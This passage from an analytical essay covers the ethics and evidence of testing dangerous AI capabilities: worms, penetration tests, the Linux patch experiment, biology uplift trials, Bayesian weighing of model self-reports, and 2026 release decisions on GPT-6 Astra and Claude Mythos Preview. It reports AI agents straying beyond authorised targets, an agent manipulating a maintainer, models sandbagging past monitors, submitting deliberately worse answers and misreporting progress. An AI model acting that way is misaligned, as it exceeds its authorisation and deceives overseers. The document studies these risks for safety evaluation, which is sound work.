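Nicholas Weaver, who had helped write the worm model, thought the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver 2003, *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*). Even a well-written repairing worm has to search for machines just as a harmful one does, and on the Navy's network the searching did the damage. A worm that searched more slowly would cause less traffic but would also repair machines more slowly, perhaps too slowly to overtake the harmful worm.

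Welchia presumably also repaired many computers, so its overall effect may have been better than these cases suggest. Even if so, it was unfair to the Navy, which was harmed while other people's computers were repaired.

### Attacking a system with permission

An exploit is easier to test ethically because the tester can choose the target. Testers who attack their own copy of a program affect nobody else, but attacking a stranger's server violates the owner's right to refuse and usually breaks the law, even if the tester only looks around.

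An authorised penetration test falls between these. The owner of a system hires people to attack it and report what they find. By keeping the test secret from the security staff, the owner can also learn how they respond on an ordinary working day, which is not possible with a cyber range.

The owner's permission doesn't cover a supplier's computers, even if the attack leads to them. The customers whose data is on the server haven't agreed to the attack either. *The Menlo Report* allows network owners to act on behalf of their users in some low-risk cases where asking everyone is impractical, but an attack that might expose medical records is unlikely to qualify.

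These limits matter more when an AI agent carries out the attack. A human tester can be expected to stop at the edge of the agreed target, but several of the agents in the 2026 incidents did not. A contract that forbids an agent from leaving the client's network does little unless something also blocks it from leaving.

Penetration tests also cover an unrepresentative sample of systems, because the companies that commission them are probably more careful about security than those that don't. A model that fails to break into ten of these companies might still break into one that doesn't commission tests. No single owner can authorise a realistic test of a worm, because the test would have to show what the worm does on other people's machines.

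### Reporting the flaws that a test finds

A model attacking an offline copy of a program sometimes finds a zero-day that affects everyone who uses the program, as GPT-6 Astra did several times. The testers then have a duty to those users, who were never part of the test.

The usual approach is private disclosure, in which testers first tell whoever can fix the flaw and publish the details later. The principle of justice supports this. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues point out that attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than developers can repair it, so immediate publication can help attackers most.

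Private disclosure only begins the repair, though. The security company eEye published the flaw behind Code Red 25 days before the first version of that worm appeared. Blaster appeared 26 days after Microsoft announced the flaw it exploited, and a week later the Navy still hadn't finished testing the patch. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. Models that are good at writing exploits for known flaws will probably shorten the time owners have to patch, but careful owners will still want to test a patch before installing it.

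The people who receive the reports may not be able to keep up, because a model can search for flaws all day, while someone who maintains free software may work on it only in the evenings after work. Testers can help by checking that each flaw is real and including a fix with the report. They must also guard the working exploit, since a thief could use it against anyone who hadn't yet installed a fix.

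If a maintainer never replies, the testers have to choose between leaving users exposed and warning everyone, including attackers. *The Menlo Report* gives no deadline for this. Testers might sensibly compromise by telling users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, without publishing the exploit.

### Deceiving people to test them

Testing deception is usually less dangerous than testing worms, but consent is a harder problem because asking for it can spoil the result. Wu and Lu faced this difficulty with the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on a vast number of computers. Anyone can email the developers a proposed change, called a patch. Maintainers review the patches and decide which to accept.

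In August 2020 Wu and Lu set out to demonstrate that a malicious contributor could slip a flaw past them. In their own account, they did it in four steps:

1. They found three places in the kernel where the code was one condition short of being vulnerable, and where there was also a real but minor bug nearby.
2. They wrote three small patches, each of which dealt with the minor bug but also supplied the missing condition.
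3. They emailed the patches to the Linux developers without revealing who they were.
4. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch, and sent a correct one.

Wu and Lu insisted that the experiment was safe. None of the flawed patches became part of Linux, each was under five lines long, and the correct versions fixed real bugs. They also argued that they had studied a process rather than people. Their university's ethics board agreed that this wasn't human research, but only after outsiders had seen a summary of the paper and objected. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time and for not going to the board first.

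The dispute became much worse in April 2021, when the same research group submitted new patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware, and he banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then began removing and re-examining the group's earlier work.

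Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) that the group had acted in good faith when it sent the new patches and 190 older ones that the developers were removing. Kees Cook, who had reviewed the affair with the Linux Foundation's advisory board, accepted that the intentional flaws of 2020 differed from honest mistakes in the group's other work. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021), he conceded that a message from Kroah-Hartman could have separated the two more clearly, but he defended the decision to check everything.

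That check took a lot of work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for taking part. Wu and Lu had thought carefully about the minutes that maintainers would spend on three tiny patches, but they seem not to have considered what would happen if the maintainers stopped trusting them. Some of the work resulted from Kroah-Hartman's mistaken assumption about the new patches, but it was a natural assumption to make about a group that had already sent flawed patches on purpose.

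Not everyone thought the researchers had done wrong. Giacomo Tesio, replying to the open letter, called the experiment "noble and brave" and hoped for more like it, all without the developers' knowledge. A supporter could also argue that a test with permission measures something easier, because a real attacker wouldn't ask. The developer Willy Tarreau answered Tesio that many people review patches in their spare time. He wrote that "Demonstrating a well-known weakness is easy," since everybody already knew there were too few reviewers.

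Tarreau had the stronger argument, partly because Wu and Lu had themselves acknowledged that earlier papers had described the problem and that the Linux developers knew about it. Their experiment could still have been useful if it had measured how often flawed patches get through, but three patches are far too few. Even if reviewers had approved all three, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate would run from 29% to 100%. The experiment therefore produced very little new information, despite the real burden it put on the maintainers.

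Lu and his colleagues explained in their letter that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the flawed patches. But they could have asked a few people at the top of the project without telling the reviewers. One commenter at LWN defended the researchers by comparing their study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click on the links. Another replied that a senior manager will have approved such an exercise and that employees usually accept the rules for using the company's systems when they take the job.

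The comparison with phishing tests is limited because the head of a volunteer project has less authority over its reviewers than an employer has over staff. The kernel's developers have since adopted a stricter rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, which require anyone who experiments on developers to get the explicit agreement of each person involved and fully disclose the experiment to them.

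Read strictly, that rule prevents any surprise test. Researchers could try to keep some of the surprise by promising reviewers that nothing harmful would enter the real software and asking them to agree to receive a few flawed patches at unannounced times over the following year. The volunteers would probably be more careful than usual, at least at first, so a good result would be less reassuring. If many flaws still got past them, that would be strong evidence of a problem.

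The same design could test whether an AI model can manipulate people into accepting malicious code. AISI's Mythos 5 agent tried to manipulate a GitHub maintainer in this way in July 2026, but neither he nor anyone else had agreed to a test.

### Volunteers and harmless stand-ins

Testers can sometimes keep real people in a test and replace the dangerous part with something harmless. The best example is in biology, where leading AI models have outscored experts on written tests of knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. This raises the fear that the models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but it would be unethical to test this by having amateurs make one.

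Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. They randomly assigned each volunteer to work with AI models or with only the internet. They registered their plan in advance, and independent adjudicators judged the results. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and many had ten or fewer participants.

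The models made no clear difference. Of the volunteers who had them, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A developer who looked only at the written tests might have expected the models to help a great deal. This is a good reason to run such trials, since a model's knowledge helps amateurs only if they know what to ask and can carry out the answer by hand.

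The result offers limited reassurance because only about nine people in the whole study finished the sequence. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the completion rate runs from a drop of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the models could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. The volunteers were also novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. The models dated from mid-2025, and there seems to be no published trial of this kind with a 2026 model.

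Somebody who fails at a harmless stand-in task would probably fail at the harder, dangerous one, but somebody who succeeds might still be unable to obtain the dangerous materials or avoid getting infected. Researchers can vary the harmless tasks to see which steps cause the most trouble, but they can't check how well those tasks predict success at the dangerous one without doing the dangerous work.

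For hacking, the stand-in can be much closer to a real attack. Researchers could have novices attack a sealed cyber range, with or without a model's help, using real exploits on real machines set up for a fictional company. They could also recruit a security team to defend it. If everyone agreed beforehand that an attack might come at any time over several weeks, the defenders would have to do their ordinary work while they waited, so they would be a little more like the tired person on the night shift.

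## Deciding on release when a capability remains untested

A developer can run every safe test and still not know whether its model has a particular dangerous ability, such as writing a worm that would spread across the real Internet. It then has to decide whether to release the model anyway. Asking the model takes almost no effort, so it is worth working out how much the answer should change the developer's mind.

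### What a model's answer adds

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models could write such a worm, and a tester asks each model whether it could. Suppose 90% of the capable models say they can, and so do 60% of the others, since models are often overconfident. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them for any dangerous ability.

Among the capable models, 180 say "I can" and 20 say "I cannot". Among the rest, 480 say "I can" and 320 say "I cannot". So 180 of the 660 models that claim the ability have it, or about 27%, and so do 20 of the 340 that deny it, or about 6%. Bayes' theorem gives the first result directly:

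P(capable | "I can") = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.27

The tester started at 20%, so the model's claim to have the ability changes the estimate little. The denial seems much more useful, but only because of the assumption that few capable models would deny the ability. The table varies that assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Capable models that say "I cannot" | Chance of the ability after "I can" | Chance of the ability after "I cannot" |
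|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% |
| 10% | 27% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 24% |

If half of the models that have the ability would answer "I cannot", a model that gives this answer still has a 24% chance of having the ability. This is slightly higher than before the tester asked, because models without the ability give the same answer only 40% of the time.

So many incapable models claim the ability that, even if every capable model claimed it too, a claim would raise the chance that a model has it to only 29%. But testers can check a claim by asking the model for the program, reading it, and running parts of it in a sandbox. If the model denies having the ability, they have no program to check and must take the denial on trust.

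Asking the model again doesn't help much. If three denials were independent, they would lower the chance that it has the ability from 20% to about 0.4%. But a model that is hiding an ability will deny it every time, and one that is mistaken will probably repeat its mistake.

Some evidence suggests that a capable model could get away with a false denial. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted. But the result makes it hard to justify assuming that only one capable model in ten would deny an ability.

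A developer should therefore treat "I can" as a reason to test further, and should not treat "I cannot" as a reason to stop.

### Extending a track record

A model with a long record of accurate answers might deserve more trust. Suppose testers ask a model whether it can do each of several hundred tasks that are safe to test, and then test it on all of them. The model turns out to be capable of 100, and it had answered "I can" for each of those. The Clopper–Pearson method puts its long-run rate of false denials on such tasks below about 4%. If that limit also held for the worm, a denial would leave at most about a 2% chance that the model has the capability.

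A model that reports its tested capabilities accurately may not do the same for untested ones, because the tasks differ. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities became less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, even when the questions were short and harmless.

A model's incentives may also differ between capabilities. It has no obvious reason to deny that it can sort a list, but it has a reason to deny that it can write a computer worm if it expects the developer to restrict it for that ability. Its past honesty about sorting lists is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest about writing worms.

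Doubt about whether a model's record on safe tasks carries over to dangerous ones can easily matter more than the record. Suppose the record is perfect, but the testers see a 50% chance that the model answers differently about dangerous tasks, in which case a capable model would deny the ability half the time. After a denial, there is still about a 14% chance that the model has the ability. Reducing the testers' doubt from 50% to 10% lowers that chance to about 3%, while adding another thousand safe tasks to the record doesn't change it.

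Testers could reduce the doubt by making it harder for the model to tell which answers they will check. They could ask the model about 200 dangerous-sounding abilities, all of which they could test in a sandbox, and then test a random half. A model that lied about even ten would almost certainly have lied about at least one in the tested half. Finding no lies would be much better evidence of honesty than a record on harmless tasks. It still wouldn't fully remove the doubt about the worm, because a capable model could probably work out that nobody was going to release one to check.

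### Other indirect evidence

Developers can also test component steps, look at related models, or follow trends. None of these requires believing the model.

If an attack needs several skills and the model lacks one of them, it can't carry out the attack alone. But a model that can do every step separately might still fail to combine them. A missing skill is reassuring only if the experts chose the right skill to test, and an attacker might still supply that skill or find a way around it.

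OpenAI couldn't directly test whether Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new biological threat, so it relied on component tests. It gave the model four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, such as working out how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI reports that Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, scoring 0.40 on the protein task against a threshold of 0.60.

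The thresholds are the weak part. OpenAI admits that they were difficult to set for three of the tasks, and it based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The measured score of 0.40 is being compared with an opinion that 0.60 would be worrying.

OpenAI tested for a lower level of biological risk with questions about practical laboratory knowledge. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold. But it refused or only partly answered many of the others, and OpenAI counted those as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Counting them this way avoids mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it exaggerates the ability of a model that refuses questions it couldn't have answered.

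Using results from related models takes even less work. A developer can accept a model that is weaker than one already judged safe. It can also accept a model about as strong as one that safeguards have made safe, if the new model will have the same safeguards. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow but dangerous area. A new kind of ability, such as using a computer, may also need its own assessment, even in a model with lower scores.

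Estimating a model's ability from its predecessor's record works worst when the new model is much better. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so very reliably, in a test without some of the browser's normal protections. An estimate based on the older model would have been badly wrong.

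A forecast based on past trends accounts for improvement, but it can be wrong if the pace changes. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately. Even a precise trend in overall ability wouldn't show when a model will first have a particular skill, such as taking over a network.

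### The comparison with nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapons are a well-known case of experts vouching for something they no longer test. The country has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992, but the heads of its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Their staff take sample weapons apart to look for ageing, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and simulate explosions on supercomputers.

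They also compare margins with uncertainties. If a component must deliver a certain amount of energy for the weapon to work, the margin *M* is how much more than that they expect it to deliver, and the uncertainty *U* is how far off their estimate could be. They want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

This method still depends on data from past tests, so it doesn't show that indirect evidence alone is enough. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and scientists use the results to check their simulations. They mostly study whether weapons of tested designs still work after decades in storage.

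A new AI model is more like a new warhead design. Testers can't calculate a margin for a self-spreading program, because they don't know how much skill it takes to make one that spreads widely. Their closest equivalent to records of past nuclear tests is the history of worms such as Code Red, which spread among the computers of 2001. A model could also deliberately underperform during testing, which a warhead can't do.

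The weapons laboratories also have to show that something works, and their archive of more than 1,000 explosions is good evidence for that. A developer usually wants to show that a model can't do something, and no similar archive exists for that kind of claim.

### Weighing the loss against the delay

A developer that can't settle whether the ability exists can still compare the risks. A simple rule is to hold the model back if

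p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, *L* is the average loss that releasing it now would cause if it does, and *C* is the cost of delay. *L* has to allow for the chance that nobody misuses the model. *C* includes lost revenue, and also the harm to people who would have used the model for something good, such as repairing software.

Suppose the loss would be $2 billion and the delay would cost $150 million. Holding back is worthwhile if *p* is above 7.5%. At the original estimate of 20%, the expected loss is $400 million, so the developer should wait. If the model denies the ability and the developer accepts the 6% figure, the expected loss falls to about $120 million and the rule favours release. But if half of all capable models would lie, *p* is 24%, the expected loss is about $480 million, and the developer should wait. The decision therefore depends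 on an assumption about the model's honesty that the developer can't check.

The obvious objection is that the loss is itself a guess. With *p* at 6%, raising the estimated loss from $2 billion to $2.6 billion is enough to reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate the damage from an unreleased worm that precisely. Rare disasters make the estimate even less reliable. A 1% chance of a $500 billion loss adds $5 billion to the average loss, so two careful people who disagree about that 1% can reach opposite decisions about release.

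This objection is a strong reason to distrust the answer but a weaker reason to skip the calculation. The developer still has to choose, and releasing implies that it thinks *p* × *L* is smaller than *C*, even if nobody wrote the numbers down. Writing them down lets other people see which guess the decision depends on. If release is the better choice only when the loss is below $2.6 billion, they can argue about whether the loss would be that low.

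The rule also treats release as a single yes-or-no choice. Developers can give a model to a few users or release it with some abilities blocked, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first restricted Astra before it knew what the model could do. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

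A model can reach that level by exploiting zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI couldn't test Astra on every such system, so it took precautions in case Astra could do this. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

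By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, a first for any of its models, based on benchmarks and on experts' tests against a well-protected browser and operating system.

The system card, published two days later, explains that the experts in those tests could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had accepted the first success, it would have credited Astra with an ability the model hadn't yet demonstrated.

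The designation still went beyond the evidence. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and Astra had not beaten the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. But erring on the side of caution made OpenAI's next decision easier. Once it assumed that Astra was dangerous, it no longer had to find out exactly how dangerous, only whether the safeguards worked, and it could test those without attacking anyone.

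The safeguards limit what most users can get. OpenAI found that Astra normally completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later. When the company tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

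This caution burdens ordinary users, because the safeguards can interrupt legitimate work even when it has nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but that a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

The evidence OpenAI gives for the Critical rating includes no self-reports from Astra. The safeguards on the released version do rely somewhat on the model's honesty, because one of the monitors checks its written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

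### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, when it chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic said it limited the release because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers on its own, which could help attackers as well as defenders trying to repair software.

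The evidence came from tests on real software, standard benchmarks and outside testers. In the outside tests, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network but not an industrial one, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Anthropic restricted the model despite these failures, which was reasonable because its successes were already dangerous enough.

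It also checked whether Mythos Preview was hiding abilities. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious. In one record, Mythos Preview had found the answers to a task and then deliberately submitted a less accurate solution, apparently to avoid looking like it had cheated. None of the reviewed records showed it trying to seem less capable. The check would have missed an ability the model hid without leaving signs in the records.

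As with Astra, the published case for the restriction includes no self-report about hacking. Anthropic had reason to be wary of such reports. In one mistake it describes, Mythos Preview told a user that a training run had reached 100% of its target. When the user doubted this, the model found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require the limited release. The company had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research under that policy, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its judgement on automated research depended heavily on opinion, because Mythos Preview had outgrown nearly all of its tests of research ability. Anthropic relied mainly on what its staff had noticed while working with the model. It also surveyed 18 of them, and one thought the model could already replace an entry-level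 researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The two companies limited access in different ways. Anthropic chose its users carefully and monitored them, but did not block their requests. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely and relied on filters to withhold its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's approach is safer if filters are easy to get around, but it denies the model to the many people who would have used it harmlessly.

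### Who should decide

In both cases the developer designed the tests, judged the results and approved its own safeguards. At OpenAI, a safety group made a recommendation and the company's leaders decided. At Anthropic, a senior officer has the final say on risk assessments. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

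The decision rule shows why the critics have a point. A developer that considers only its own interests will release too early, because delay mostly hurts the developer, while a harmful release would mostly hurt other people. Competition adds to the pressure to release early. A company can also reverse a voluntary restriction, such as Anthropic's.

The developers can reply that they know their models best, and that they restricted both models even though this put them at some disadvantage. With Astra, OpenAI's own experts found more dangerous abilities than Irregular did. These cases show that developers don't always play down the danger, but they don't guarantee that the next decision will be cautious. A company can also benefit from announcing that its model is dangerously powerful, because the announcement advertises the model's power.

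Outside testing before release has grown quickly in the United States, but it remains voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate models before and after public release. With these agreements, every major American developer takes part in the testing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes gave it model versions with weaker safeguards so it could look for national security risks.

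In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before a wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the order doesn't require developers to get a licence or let the government block a release, and that which models it covers will depend on a classified test.

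Semafor reported in August that the government did not plan to publish its framework for judging them either. AI safety advocates objected, and Semafor's columnist agreed that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines by secret methods. But he suspected the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He also thought it might have good reason to keep its knowledge of new hacking abilities private. He may be right, but even a good assessment can't reassure the public if it is secret.

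Britain's AISI has more money than CAISI and publishes more of its work. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, whereas CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. But it has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the limited release.

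Thirty days is also a short time for outsiders to test a new model. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so government testers would have to rely on tests prepared before the model arrived. Like the developer, they couldn't release a worm. But a company that stands to lose $150 million by waiting shouldn't be the only one estimating the probability, the loss and the cost of delay. The testers could ask for the developer's estimates and put forward their own.
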